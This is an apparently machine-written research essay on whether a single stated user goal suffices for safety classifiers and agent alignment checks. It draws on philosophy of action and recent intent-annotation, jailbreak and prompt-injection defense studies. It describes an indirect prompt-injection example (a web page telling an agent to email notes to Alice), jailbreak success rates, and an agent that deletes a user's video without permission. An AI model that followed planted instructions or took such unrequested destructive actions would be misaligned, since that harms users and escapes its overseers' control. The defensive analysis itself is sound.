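# Whether one stated goal can capture what a multi-part request is for

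## Requests, goals and safety judgments

People often ask an AI assistant for several things in one conversation, and what they want can change along the way. Someone may ask for a table, then a letter based on it, and then decide against the letter. Companies that run AI assistants commonly add a safety classifier, a model that labels a request, an answer or a whole conversation as safe or harmful. Harm often depends on the user's goal, since the same paragraph about picking locks may help a locksmith or a burglar. A classifier could therefore judge a one-sentence summary of that goal, but a conversation with five requests may have no single goal, and then it is unclear what the summary should contain.

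Designers have at least five options. They can state the request's goal in one sentence, choose a main purpose and place the others under it, list several goals without ranking them, or keep a record of goals that changes when the user's goals do. They can also stop inferring goals and judge the assistant's answer instead. Philosophers of action worked out most of the vocabulary needed to compare these options decades before today's AI assistants existed.

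### Goals, means and intent

A request is a message, or part of one, that asks the assistant to do something. A goal (or aim) is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about. "Put these notes in a table" is a request that reveals very little about the goal, because people make tables for many reasons. When a person does one thing in the hope of getting another, the first is the means and the second is the end. Most things in the middle of a project are both. The table, for example, is the end of sorting the notes and a means to whatever the table is for.

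Some users say what their request is for. This stated goal may be untrue or incomplete. The user's intent is what they are actually trying to achieve, which an observer can only infer.

The usual way to find out what people are doing something for is to ask them why. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined an action as intentional when a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates this sense from two others. "Why?" may be a request for evidence, as when someone reports what the cafeteria is serving. It may also be a request for a cause, such as a blown fuse when the lights go out. In Anscombe's sense, it is a request for a person's reason, such as a need for coffee when a man walks out of a lecture.

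Anscombe's best-known example is a man at a pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, he moves his arm up and down because he is operating the pump, and he operates the pump because he is pumping water. The water is poisoned, and he is pumping it to kill the people in the house, which he hopes will bring world peace. Anscombe treats the arm movement, the pumping and the poisoning as one action under several descriptions. The descriptions form a series in which each gives the man's intention in doing what the previous one describes.

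This applies only if the man knows what he is doing. If he answers that he had no idea he was pumping water, he is not pumping water intentionally. The entry on intention in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man without knowing the man is his father, and so does not intentionally strike his father.

Chains of reasons also end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a chain as continuing until it reaches something the person does for its own sake. A person's chains need not all end in the same place. Anscombe criticizes the Aristotelian argument for a final end to human action, and the man in her example is doing other things with the pump handle at the same time.

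A harder case is the man who knows about the poison and pumps anyway because pumping is his job. Anscombe imagines him replying that he didn't care about the poison. By her criterion, this reply is not an answer to "Why are you poisoning them?", which seems to make the poisoning unintentional. She then asks whether people can settle their intentions just by saying what they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, however, the man poisons the household intentionally because he foresees it, although he neither intends nor wants it. On both readings, poisoning the household is not one of his goals.

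Anscombe starts from actions already under way, whereas Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) starts from intentions for the future, which it treats as parts of larger plans that people use to coordinate what they do over time and with one another. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns this account into a design for an artificial agent whose plans are partial. For example, someone might decide to buy a book but leave open which route to take to the shop and which credit card to use. She has good reason to leave these gaps, because working out details takes time and the world may change before she needs them. Later she has to fill them in with subplans, so the finished plan has a hierarchy of means to its end.

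Plans are also stable but not permanent. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) treats keeping a prior intention as the default, though a relevant change in belief or desire can upset it.

A user may send a first message before working out the detailed steps of a plan, or with no plan beyond that message. At that point, there may be no correct answer to what the whole conversation is for, even if we could read the user's mind.

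### Four kinds of multi-part request

A multi-part request is a message or conversation that asks for more than one thing. The parts can relate to the user's goals in at least four ways, and one conversation can mix them.

Often the parts of a request are steps toward one goal. A user planning a trip asks for flights, then a hotel near the station, then a packing list, and the answer to "Why?" is the trip each time. In Bratman's terms, the user has a partial plan and fills in more of it with each message.

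Other parts serve independent ends, as when someone asks in one message for a spreadsheet formula and a birthday poem. Bratman describes an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the player knows that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Trying for both is still reasonable because each target is hard to hit. Bratman uses the case in an argument about what the player can rationally intend, but it also shows that two aims that look independent may be a hedge, as when a user asks for two different letters but means to send only one.

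One act can also serve two goals. Someone may cycle to work both to save the fare and to get fit, and neither goal is a means to the other. When a single request has two goals like this, an observer may miss one, because after finding one good answer to "Why?" they have no particular reason to look for another.

Finally, a user can replace one end with another. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, an agent who gives up a plan that was a means to some end normally keeps the end and looks for another way to reach it. If the plan was not a means to anything else she intends, she has no such end to return to, though the desire behind the plan may survive. A user might say "Forget that, do this instead" in either case. For example, a user who cancels a search for trains and asks for flights is still going on the trip, but one who asks for a refund letter instead probably isn't.

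### The landlord's five requests

Here is a conversation that contains most of these difficulties. A landlord asks an assistant to:

1. turn his notes into a rent ledger for a former tenant;
2. draft a reference letter for her;
3. drop the reference letter and draft a demand for $900 that she owes;
4. find out where she works now;
5. write to her employer about the debt.

At least three goals could lie behind this: to give the tenant a reference, to recover the debt, and to put pressure on her.

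The ledger is compatible with all three. It could support a reference by showing that she mostly paid on time, or it could establish what she owes, and the landlord may not have decided which when he asked for it. Request 3 plainly replaces request 2, but whether his goal changed depends on what the reference was for. If he meant to do her a favor and changed his mind when he saw the total, he gave up a goal. If the reference was a friendly gesture meant to get her to pay, he wanted the money all along and changed only how he tried to get it.

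Requests 4 and 5 look like two steps, since he has to know who the employer is to write to it. Taken alone, though, request 4 is dual-use, meaning its answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A creditor who has won in court may need to know where the debtor works to collect from her wages. The letter to the employer may have two ends, getting the $900 and making trouble for her at work. The trouble may instead be his means of getting the money, or he may not care about it, like the man at the pump who was only doing his job.

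### What a safety classifier does with a request

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a current safety classifier from the chip company NVIDIA, a small model with about four billion parameters. It takes the user's text, any accompanying image, and the assistant's answer if the operator wants that checked too. The operator can also add a custom policy that describes in ordinary prose what to allow and forbid. The model labels the request and the answer as safe or unsafe. On demand, it also lists the harm categories involved, such as fraud, manipulation or malware, and it can write brief reasoning before giving the labels.

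The output format has no field for the user's goal, which is normal for a safety classifier. According to Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, most safety classifiers go straight from prompt to label without stating how they interpreted the prompt. The paper proposes adding a one-sentence description of intent. Generating any such extra text takes time. The NVIDIA model needs about 33 milliseconds on average to apply a custom policy to a text when it returns only the label, and longer when it reasons first. Singh and colleagues also found that reasoning did not uniformly improve accuracy, and they recommend the label-only mode where speed matters.

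A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can judge a harmful request safe, which is a miss, or it can flag a harmless one. If the assistant then refuses the harmless request, that is an over-refusal. If the letter to the employer is harmful and the ledger is fine, letting the letter through is a miss and blocking the ledger is an over-refusal. A designer can always eliminate one error by accepting more of the other. For example, a classifier that flags everything never misses a harmful request. A low rate of either error therefore means little on its own.

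Singh and colleagues ran their model on harmless charts, diagrams and scanned documents, and it wrongly flagged 3.0% of them on average, compared with 2.6% for the best competitor. Documents were the main source of these errors, because forms and scanned pages can resemble private material. The ledger, a scanned page of rent records with a tenant's name at the top, could plausibly be flagged for the same reason.

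Counting a classifier's errors requires correct answers to compare with, and people dispute those answers. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another classifier, reports that a substantial share of its apparent errors came from benchmark labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. That conclusion warrants some caution because the developers have an interest in defending their own model. The paper also reports real errors, including flags on harmless questions about family gatherings and romantic interest.

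### When a short account is enough

The landlord's conversation can fit into one sentence: "The user wants to give a former tenant a reference and to recover a debt from her and to put pressure on her." A writer can turn any list of goals into one sentence by putting "and" between the items. In that trivial sense one statement always suffices, and the number of sentences is only a matter of punctuation.

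What matters is whether the short account preserves whatever the verdict depends on. Write *A*(*c*) for the short account of a conversation *c*, and *V*(*c*) for the verdict that *c* needs under a given policy. The account is sufficient if, for every pair of conversations *c* and *d*,

*A*(*c*) = *A*(*d*) implies *V*(*c*) = *V*(*d*).

In other words, someone who saw only the account could always work out the right verdict. A way of writing accounts fails if even one pair of conversations has the same account but needs different verdicts.

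The account "The user wants to recover $900 from a former tenant" fits both a landlord who stops after request 3, a demand addressed to the tenant herself, and one who goes on to request 5, a letter to her employer. If the operator's policy allows demands to a debtor but forbids disclosing her debts to others, the two conversations need different verdicts, and the account fails because it doesn't distinguish them. Adding "by writing to her employer" fixes this. The account is still one sentence with one goal, because the added words describe a means.

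A list of goals can also fail to capture what a request is for, because it can omit how the goals relate. One landlord might want to give a tenant a reference and, separately, collect a debt from her. Another might give her the reference only if she pays. "Give a reference; recover the debt" describes both requests, but a reviewer might well accept the first conversation and stop the second, where the landlord is using the reference as leverage.

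Some omissions, however, are harmless. Two conversations that differ only in whether the landlord once considered writing a reference probably need the same safety verdict, so an account can leave out that goal and still pass. An assistant that has to know which letter to write could less easily leave it out.

The test's result depends on the policy being applied. Some classifiers accept custom policies, so an account may be sufficient for one operator and not for another. The result also depends on how fine the verdict is. An account can be sufficient for labeling the whole conversation but not for deciding which of the five requests to refuse. The pairs have to be ones on which competent reviewers would agree, since reviewers often dispute labels. Finally, the account has to describe aims in words that someone could write before judging them. "The user wants help with something harmful"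 passes the test only because it already states the verdict.

Even a true and complete account of a person's goals can leave out whether they are knowingly doing something dangerous. Two men working at pumps may both want only their wages, even though one is pumping clean water and the other knows he is pumping poison.

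## The case for one sentence of intent

No short account of a person's goals will capture everything a verdict might depend on, but a designer still has to choose some account. A single sentence is a strong option because people can write and read it quickly, and they can check it.

An intent statement, a one-sentence description of what the user is trying to achieve, can help an operator see where a classifier went wrong. One of the classifiers that Ferrao and colleagues trained flagged a Portuguese request for a Python program that downloads YouTube videos as harmful. With only that label, an operator would have had to guess at the reason. But the classifier had also produced an intent statement, which correctly described a script for downloading YouTube videos, so the error lay in the step from the goal to the verdict. In other cases the intent statement might be wrong, which means the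 classifier misread the request. It might even be wrong when the verdict is right, which should worry anyone about to rely on that classifier.

To state the intent in one sentence of about a dozen words, a writer also has to decide what the person wants, even when a long prompt surrounds the request with a story, a job title and several paragraphs of background. Finally, one sentence is easy to score. A judge can check whether it describes the same goal as a human annotator's sentence. With a list, the judge would also have to match up the items and decide how much to deduct for a missing one.

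These are only reasons to expect that a sentence of intent will help. The most direct evidence that it does comes from AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety), the dataset Ferrao and colleagues built to test the idea.

### Building the AIMS dataset

Ferrao and colleagues started from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labeled safe or harmful, and looked for prompts where intent was likely to matter. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of its English training set and ran them on the rest. They then kept the prompts for which the classifiers gave no clear result, with an average estimated probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. WildGuardMix marks 70.1% of these as adversarial, meaning they are framed in ways people use to get around a model's safeguards.

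Six university students annotated the prompts in October 2025. Without seeing a prompt's original label, they wrote a sentence describing the user's intent and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, which Ferrao and colleagues later collapsed into safe and harmful. The median annotation took 57 seconds. The students produced 1,946 annotations, of which 222 were excluded, mostly because an annotator had flagged the prompt for removal, for instance as nonsensical or too ambiguous. That left 1,724 annotations on 1,275 prompts.

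The guidelines told annotators to "identify the main goal", meaning the information or output the user wants from the system. Annotators were not to guess motives beyond the text or describe any disguise the prompt used. The resulting sentences have a median length of 11 words. A typical one, for a prompt asking for an insult about someone's hairy back, is "Get ways to insult someone".

In Anscombe's terms, that sentence stops at the first answer to "Why?" and leaves out what the insult is for. An AIMS sentence is closer to a cleaned-up version of the request than to a full account of what the user is trying to achieve. The restriction is sensible, since the annotators had only the prompt to go on, but it limits what the results can show. For the landlord's fourth request, an annotator following these guidelines would probably write "Find out where a former tenant works", but the verdict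 on that request depends on why he wants to know.

Some prompts were also hard to summarize in one sentence. A few annotations run past 20 words, which Ferrao and colleagues attribute to prompts with complex or many-sided intents. The annotators seem to have handled some requests with more than one goal by writing a longer sentence. Prompts too ambiguous to summarize may have been excluded from the dataset.

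To measure agreement, Ferrao and colleagues had at least two people annotate 225 of the prompts. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the question of safe or harmful, the annotators reached 0.55, which is moderate. This is not surprising for prompts chosen because they were hard. The annotators also disagreed with WildGuardMix's original label on 27.5% of the prompts.

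The sentences varied too. Two annotators' sentences for the same prompt averaged 0.62 on a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was simply asked for the user's intent, and its sentences averaged only 0.50 against the human ones.

### Four ways to train on a sentence

Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers on AIMS in four ways and tested them on five outside benchmarks. Among these are XSTest, which checks for over-refusal, and ToxicChat, which consists of prompts from real users. The score throughout is F1 for the harmful class. If *P* is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful and *R* is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, then

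F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. One version of Llama-3.1-8B learned to output only the label, and another learned to write the intent first and then the label. On two validation sets, the label-only version averaged 0.668 and the intent version 0.750, the largest gap in the study between leaving the sentence out and writing it. Without training, the model reached at most 0.687 when it reasoned step by step before answering. On the five test benchmarks, the intent version averaged 0.792, compared with 0.749 for the same model before training.

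The second method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The better answer was always the human annotation. To get worse ones, Ferrao and colleagues sampled alternative intents from the fine-tuned model, discarded the accompanying labels, and had the model predict a new label given each intent. One variant used intents that led to the wrong label, and the other used intents that led to the right label but misdescribed the user's goal. The selected runs scored 0.812 and 0.809, but over ten separately generated sets of pairs the variants averaged 0.795 and 0.786. On average, then, this training barely changed the model's earlier score of 0.792.

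In the third method, distillation, a large "teacher" model writes explanations of the correct labels and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce them. Adding an intent to the explanation improved the student's score in 9 of 12 pairings of teacher and student. As a control, Ferrao and colleagues kept the models and prompts fixed and changed only the annotations. The best student scored 0.800 with the original WildGuardMix labels, 0.811 with the new human labels, and 0.822 with the human labels and intents, so the new labels and the intents each added 0.011.

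The last method is reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the model writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning, an intent statement and a label, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward is a product of four scores:

*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(label) × *R*(length) × *R*(intent).

- The format score is 1 for a clean answer, 0.5 for one with minor trailing characters, 0.1 for one that rambles on, and 0 for one that a program can't read.
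- The label score is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one.
- The length score is 1 if the intent statement is between 50% and 150% as long as the human one, and 0.5 otherwise.
- For the intent score, a second model compares the statement with the human one and gives 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a decent match or 0.1 for a bad match.

Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. An attempt with the wrong label gets no reward, however well it describes the user's goal. An attempt with the right label, a clean format and a suitable length still receives only 0.1 if it gets the goal wrong. If the scores were added instead, that attempt would keep most of its reward.

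The judge of intent is imperfect. Ferrao and colleagues found that it agreed with a domain expert about whether an intent was bad enough to reject on 74% of a sample of 100, while two human raters agreed with each other on 80%.

The model averaged an F1 of 0.836 across the five benchmarks when trained with the full reward, and 0.818 when the reward covered only format and label. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, scored 0.815, and the best dedicated safety classifier in the comparison scored 0.809. The 0.836 is a strong result for a model with only eight billion parameters, trained on AIMS's small set of prompts.

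### How much of the gain comes from the sentence

The gain from 0.818 to 0.836 measures the benefit of rewarding a good intent statement over merely requiring one. The prompt told both models to reason about the user's intent and write it down, and their training runs differed only in whether the reward depended on what they wrote. GPT-5.4 also had to write a one-sentence intent before its label. The gain mixes two changes, since the full reward added both a length score and an intent score.

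The gain also varies by benchmark. The full reward raised F1 from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat. It raised F1 slightly on a third benchmark and lowered it on the other two. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, 0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847, overlap slightly. The improvement seems likely to be real and to come mostly from harmless requests that look alarming.

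For the choice between one goal and several, the study has a more basic limit. Every annotation was a single sentence and the classifiers judged every prompt by itself, so no condition had a list of goals to compare with the sentence. The length score would even have discouraged one. A model that named three goals where the annotator had named one would often have exceeded 150% of the human length and lost half its reward. AIMS supports one sentence over no sentence, and it leaves open whether two or three would have done better. (Conversations, where the missing goals may matter most, come up in a later section.)

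The classifiers also had the whole prompt when they chose a label, so their sentences didn't have to pass the earlier test of sufficiency, that someone who sees only the account can work out the verdict. The error analysis suggests they often wouldn't have passed. Ferrao and colleagues examined the fine-tuned model's 61 errors on held-out AIMS prompts, 205 on a WildGuard test set and 252 on ToxicChat. On the first two datasets, most errors were misses (64% and 69%). In these cases the intent statement often repeated the prompt's innocent framing and left out the harmful part, so a reviewer who saw only that statement would have made the same mistake.

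On ToxicChat, 52% of the errors were harmless prompts that the model flagged. Often the model stated the intent correctly but still reached the wrong verdict. For the prompt "Impersonate a data scientist", the fine-tuned model and the reinforcement-learning model wrote identical intent sentences, but the fine-tuned model labeled the prompt harmful and the reinforcement-learning model labeled it safe. The reinforcement-learning model corrected 71 of these false alarms, and in six of them the two models' sentences shared most of their words. In those six cases, training had changed how the model got from the sentence to the verdict.

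At least one of the later training methods corrected between 66% and 73% of the errors in each dataset. The remaining errors included dual-use requests whose labels people dispute, and a request for "hot truth or dare tasks" that annotators had labeled safe but every model flagged. A more accurate sentence of intent would probably not settle cases like these.

Writing the sentence takes very little time. In a batched test on one graphics processor, the fine-tuned Llama model took 4.66 milliseconds per prompt, less than any dedicated safety classifier in the comparison. The reinforcement-learning model took 25.28 milliseconds, mainly because it writes out its reasoning first. It produced about 194 tokens (word fragments) per prompt, compared with 18 for the fine-tuned model, which outputs only an intent and a label.

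### Inferring an intent from the answer as well

Earlier systems also asked a model to state the user's intent before judging a request, but they had no human-written intents to learn from. In *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs' Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have a model do this twice. First, the model states the intent behind the request and decides whether to refuse. If the request passes, the assistant drafts an answer. The model then infers from the draft what someone who wanted that answer might be trying to do, and decides again. The second check is meant for requests whose purpose is easier to see in the answer than in the wording.

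Tong and colleagues tested this against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one benchmark, one multi-message attack succeeded 47% of the time with no defense. The best of seven other defenses reduced this to 23%, and inferring intent in both directions reduced it to 0%. Inferring intent this way also reduced the success rate of a second multi-message attack from 23% to 2%.

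These are large effects, but it's hard to say how much the stated intent contributed. The method also adds two explicit decisions about refusal and a check of the answer, which may catch harm even without a stated goal. In its formulas, each check uses the current request or the current answer, with no running record of what the user has wanted so far. The method infers an intent at each turn but doesn't have to reconcile it with the next turn's intent.

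### Checking an agent's actions against the user's task

An AI agent is a model that can act, for example by sending emails, editing files or making payments. It acts through tool calls, which are instructions to other software. For agents, a statement of the user's goal has a second use as the basis for a check, which takes the goal as given and tests whether the agent's next action serves it.

The main threat here is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to e-mail the agent's notes to Alice. Sending the notes is not harmful in itself, so a classifier for harmful content may well allow it. But a check that compares actions with the user's goal can block it, because it has nothing to do with summarizing the page.

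Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early check of this kind. It keeps a list rather than a sentence. Whenever the user writes a message, a language model extracts every instruction in it and adds these to the list. When the agent proposes an action *e*, the model scores how much *e* contributes to each instruction *t* on the list, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores:

*C*(*e*) = Σₜ *c*(*e*, *t*).

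If the total is zero, or below a small threshold, Task Shield blocks the action and tells the agent why, so it can try something else. Indirect help counts, so if the user wants to book a meeting room, a search for free rooms scores high even though it books nothing.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in travel, banking, office work and messaging. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the strongest attack succeeded in 47.69% of cases without a defense and in 2.07% with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent completed 69.79% of the users' tasks with Task Shield and 50.08% without it. Task Shield did not lower task completion when there was no attack: the agent completed 73.20% of tasks with it and 69.07% without it. These results come from one run per task, on one benchmark and one family of models.

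Meta's *AlignmentCheck* works from a single objective, which it takes from the user's initial prompt, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It reads the full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and looks for signs that the agent has departed from what the user asked for. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger security system that includes AlignmentCheck, and calls the alignment checks "still experimental" even though Meta was using the system in production. In a test on Meta's own data, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, the complete system reduced the rate of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%, but that result includes the effect of a separate filter for malicious text, so AlignmentCheck's own contribution can't be determined from it.

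### One objective or a list of instructions

The two designs would treat the landlord's conversation differently if an agent were carrying out his requests. In his initial prompt, the landlord asks for a rent ledger. A check that kept strictly to that objective could flag the agent's draft of the $900 demand, although he had plainly asked for it. Task Shield would allow the demand because it would be on its list of instructions. It would also let the agent send the reference letter he had dropped, because its procedure adds instructions to the list but never removes them.

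This follows from the formula because no score is negative. Adding an instruction to the list can raise an action's total but never lower it. An action that passed before will still pass after the user's next message, and some that would have failed may now pass. Over a long conversation, the list should produce fewer false alarms about things the user asked for, but it also becomes easier to satisfy.

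*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Ning and colleagues collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen, and human annotators marked each as aligned or misaligned with the user's task. They then tested three checks: Task Shield, InferAct and their own, DeAction. InferAct (Fang and colleagues, 2025) infers from the agent's behavior what single task it seems to be doing and compares this with the user's instruction. DeAction quickly approves actions that are obviously part of the task. For the rest, it looks for planted instructions, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and then decides whether it fits the user's goal.

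The precision and recall that they report imply the following error rates when all three checks ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking.

| Check | What it compares | Misaligned actions let through | Aligned actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | The action with a list of instructions | 26% | 37% |
| InferAct | One inferred task with the user's instruction | 30% | 44% |
| DeAction | The action and its likely effects with the user's instruction | 23% | 7% |

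The list did somewhat better than the single inferred task here. With two of the other three models, InferAct let fewer misaligned actions through than Task Shield, but it did so by flagging about 80% of the aligned ones. With the remaining model, the two were about equal. These results don't isolate the effect of using one goal rather than several, because the checks differ in many other ways, Ning and colleagues had to adapt both older checks to a setting they weren't designed for, and each case in the benchmark has one user task, so the list mostly held pieces of a single goal.

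DeAction's lead suggests that the number of goals may matter less than what other information a check has. In one of Ning and colleagues' examples, a user wants the subtitles from a video saved as a separate file. The agent saves them and then deletes the video, apparently to tidy up. Someone could describe the deletion as part of finishing the task, but the user never gave permission for it. A sentence stating the user's goal is unlikely to mention which files the agent should leave alone.

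Other checks from 2026 add this kind of detail to the goal. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands the user's request into a description of which actions it permits, on which targets and under which constraints. It also adds supporting steps that users rarely mention, drawn from a separate store of knowledge about how tasks are done. AgentTracer is used after an attack to trace its source, and it starts from the user request closest to the suspicious action. In a conversation with several requests, the part of the record that begins there would not include a permission the user gave earlier.

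*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check on the details of each tool call, such as the values the agent fills in. In a live test with 110 attacked tasks, the agent proposed 17 corrupted calls and the check blocked all of them. It let 48 of 50 harmless tasks go ahead, but these were all e-mail requests. The researchers also supplied the correct intent for every task instead of having a model infer it, so the results indicate what such a check can do when the user's intent is already known.

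### False alarms on longer tasks

A false alarm rate that looks tolerable for one action can become a problem over a whole task. If a check wrongly flags each legitimate action with probability *f*, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. In a seven-step task, that rate gives a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is about 39% at DeAction's rate of 7%, and a false alarm is almost certain at Task Shield's rate of 37%. These figures are rough because errors within one task are probably not independent, and because Ning and colleagues' collection has far more misaligned actions than ordinary use would.

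An agent that gets a second chance can evidently recover from many false alarms, although each one takes time. When DeAction flags an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets it propose another. In live tests, 78% of the flagged actions ended in an acceptable one. On ordinary computer tasks with no attack, an agent using the open model OpenCUA-72B succeeded 39.0% of the time without a check, 39.6% with DeAction, and about 36.5% with Task Shield or InferAct. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, DeAction lowered the success rate from 42.9% to 40.7%.

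Some of the evidence comes from tasks too short to reveal the problem. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) evaluates its check on records that average just over two steps. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. It introduces 60 harder tasks, which average 7.1 steps across about three applications and all require some replanning.

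Li and colleagues found that defenses that rely on the initial request did very badly on these tasks. One of them, Tool Filter, limits the agent at the start to tools chosen from the request. On AgentDojo, Jia and colleagues had found that GPT-4o completed 72.16% of tasks with the filter and 69.07% without it. On the harder tasks, with no attack under way, the filter reduced completion from 53.33% to 8.33%. With a stricter defense, which turns the request into a fixed program, the agent completed none. With a third, which also starts from a plan but can approve departures from it, the agent completed 30%.

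Li and colleagues did not test Task Shield or AlignmentCheck. Both judge each action as the agent proposes it, so they might do better than a filter that decides in advance. They would still have to recognize legitimate steps that the user never mentioned, which is difficult for newer checks. Ning and colleagues report that DeAction sometimes fails because it judges relevance to the task too narrowly. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes another check on individual tool calls, attributes 134 of 307 false alarms to harmless uses of sensitive tools.

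Tool Filter failed for a related reason. It blocked tools that seemed unnecessary for the original request but later turned out to be essential. For instance, when a user asks an agent to buy headphones, the shop may e-mail a one-time login code, so the agent has to open the user's mailbox to finish the purchase. Reading someone's e-mail looks suspicious next to the sentence "The user wants to buy headphones", unless the check can identify it as a step toward the purchase.

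## The case for one main purpose with others under it

A goal hierarchy records goals as a tree, in which a person pursues the lower goals for the sake of the higher ones. Like an intent statement, it puts the main purpose first, but it can also include the steps that one sentence leaves out. For example, opening a mailbox to read a login code would look less suspicious if the record placed it under paying for the headphones, and placed paying under buying them.

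Knowing the higher goals can also make an answer more useful. In *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse*, Hobbs describes an apprentice who is repairing an air compressor with typed advice from an expert in another room. The expert tells her to tighten a bolt with a ratchet wrench, and she asks what a ratchet wrench is. He replies that it is between the wheel puller and the box wrenches. His reply doesn't define the tool, but it gives her what she needs, because she wants to know what the tool is so that she can find it, and she wants to find it so that she can use it.

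### Discourse purposes and segment purposes

Much of the work on such hierarchies goes back to Grosz and Sidner's *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986). They accept that people usually have several aims in a conversation. Someone telling a story, for example, may want to entertain as well as to describe an event. But they treat one aim as foundational and call it the discourse purpose. It explains why the person is talking and why she is saying this rather than something else. Each segment of a conversation has its own purpose, which contributes to the discourse purpose either directly or through another segment.

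These purposes concern effects on the listener. In Grosz and Sidner's examples, the speaker aims to get Ruth to intend to fix a flat tire, or to believe that the campfire has started. With an AI assistant, the purpose would often be to get the assistant to write a letter or find an address. A segment purpose can therefore be closer to the request than to the user's intent, much like the sentences in AIMS. The reason for the letter may appear higher in the tree or not at all.

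Grosz and Sidner argue that there is no finite list of purposes to choose from. What a listener has to recognize is how the purposes relate to one another, and they describe two relations:

- **Dominance:** one purpose dominates another if the speaker intends the second to provide part of what would satisfy the first.
- **Satisfaction-precedence:** one purpose satisfaction-precedes another if the speaker has to satisfy it first.

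For requests to act, they give a rule for dominance. Write *I*(*x*) for the speaker's intention that the listener do *x*. Then, slightly simplified,

*I*(*A*) dominates *I*(*a*) ⇔ the speaker has both intentions and believes that doing *a* contributes to doing *A*.

If a speaker asks for a step because they believe it will help, the step belongs under the goal even if they are wrong. The steps in the conversation also don't have to add up to the whole task, because the speaker relies on the listener to supply the rest.

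In Grosz and Sidner's main example, an expert tells an apprentice to remove a flywheel. The apprentice can't find one of the two screws that hold it, then finds his tool awkward, and then gets both screws loose but can't pull the wheel off. The expert recommends a wheelpuller and explains how to use it. Their analysis gives this tree:

- The apprentice removes the flywheel.
  - The expert tells him where the other screw is.
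  - The expert identifies another tool.
  - The expert tells him how to get the wheel off.
    - The apprentice knows how to use the wheelpuller.

The three purposes directly under the top one have to come in that order. The tree differs from a general plan for removing a flywheel, which would have steps for loosening the screws and pulling off the wheel but none for what to do if a screw can't be found. Grosz and Sidner hold that people build the hierarchy as they talk, even in the rare cases where the speaker has planned everything beforehand. A hierarchy can therefore add a branch when the shop asks for a login code, which is an advantage over those defenses in Li and colleagues' tests that fixed the permitted tools or steps at the start.

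The main purpose may also go unstated until late in a text. Grosz and Sidner's other example is a short essay meant to persuade parents and teachers to guard the young against seeing too many movies. Only the last of its 16 numbered clauses states this purpose directly. Grosz and Sidner conjecture that readers form a rough version of it much earlier and use it to work out where the parts belong. A safety classifier that judges each message as it arrives would also have to work with a rough version of the main purpose.

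### Interruptions and the stack

Grosz and Sidner represent what the participants are attending to separately from the hierarchy of purposes. Each segment has a focus space, which contains the segment's purpose and whatever is salient during that segment. The spaces form a stack. If a new purpose contributes to the current one, its space goes on top. If it contributes to a purpose higher in the hierarchy, the spaces stacked above that purpose's space come off first.

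The stack helps explain how people work out what a phrase refers to. Near the end of the flywheel conversation, the expert mentions "the screw in the center". The apprentice has recently been talking about two other screws, but the wheelpuller is now at the top of the stack, so the phrase refers to the wheelpuller's central screw. The stack also limits where a new purpose can go, since only purposes still on it can dominate the new one. The full hierarchy is the better record for an overseer, because the stack is empty once the conversation is complete.

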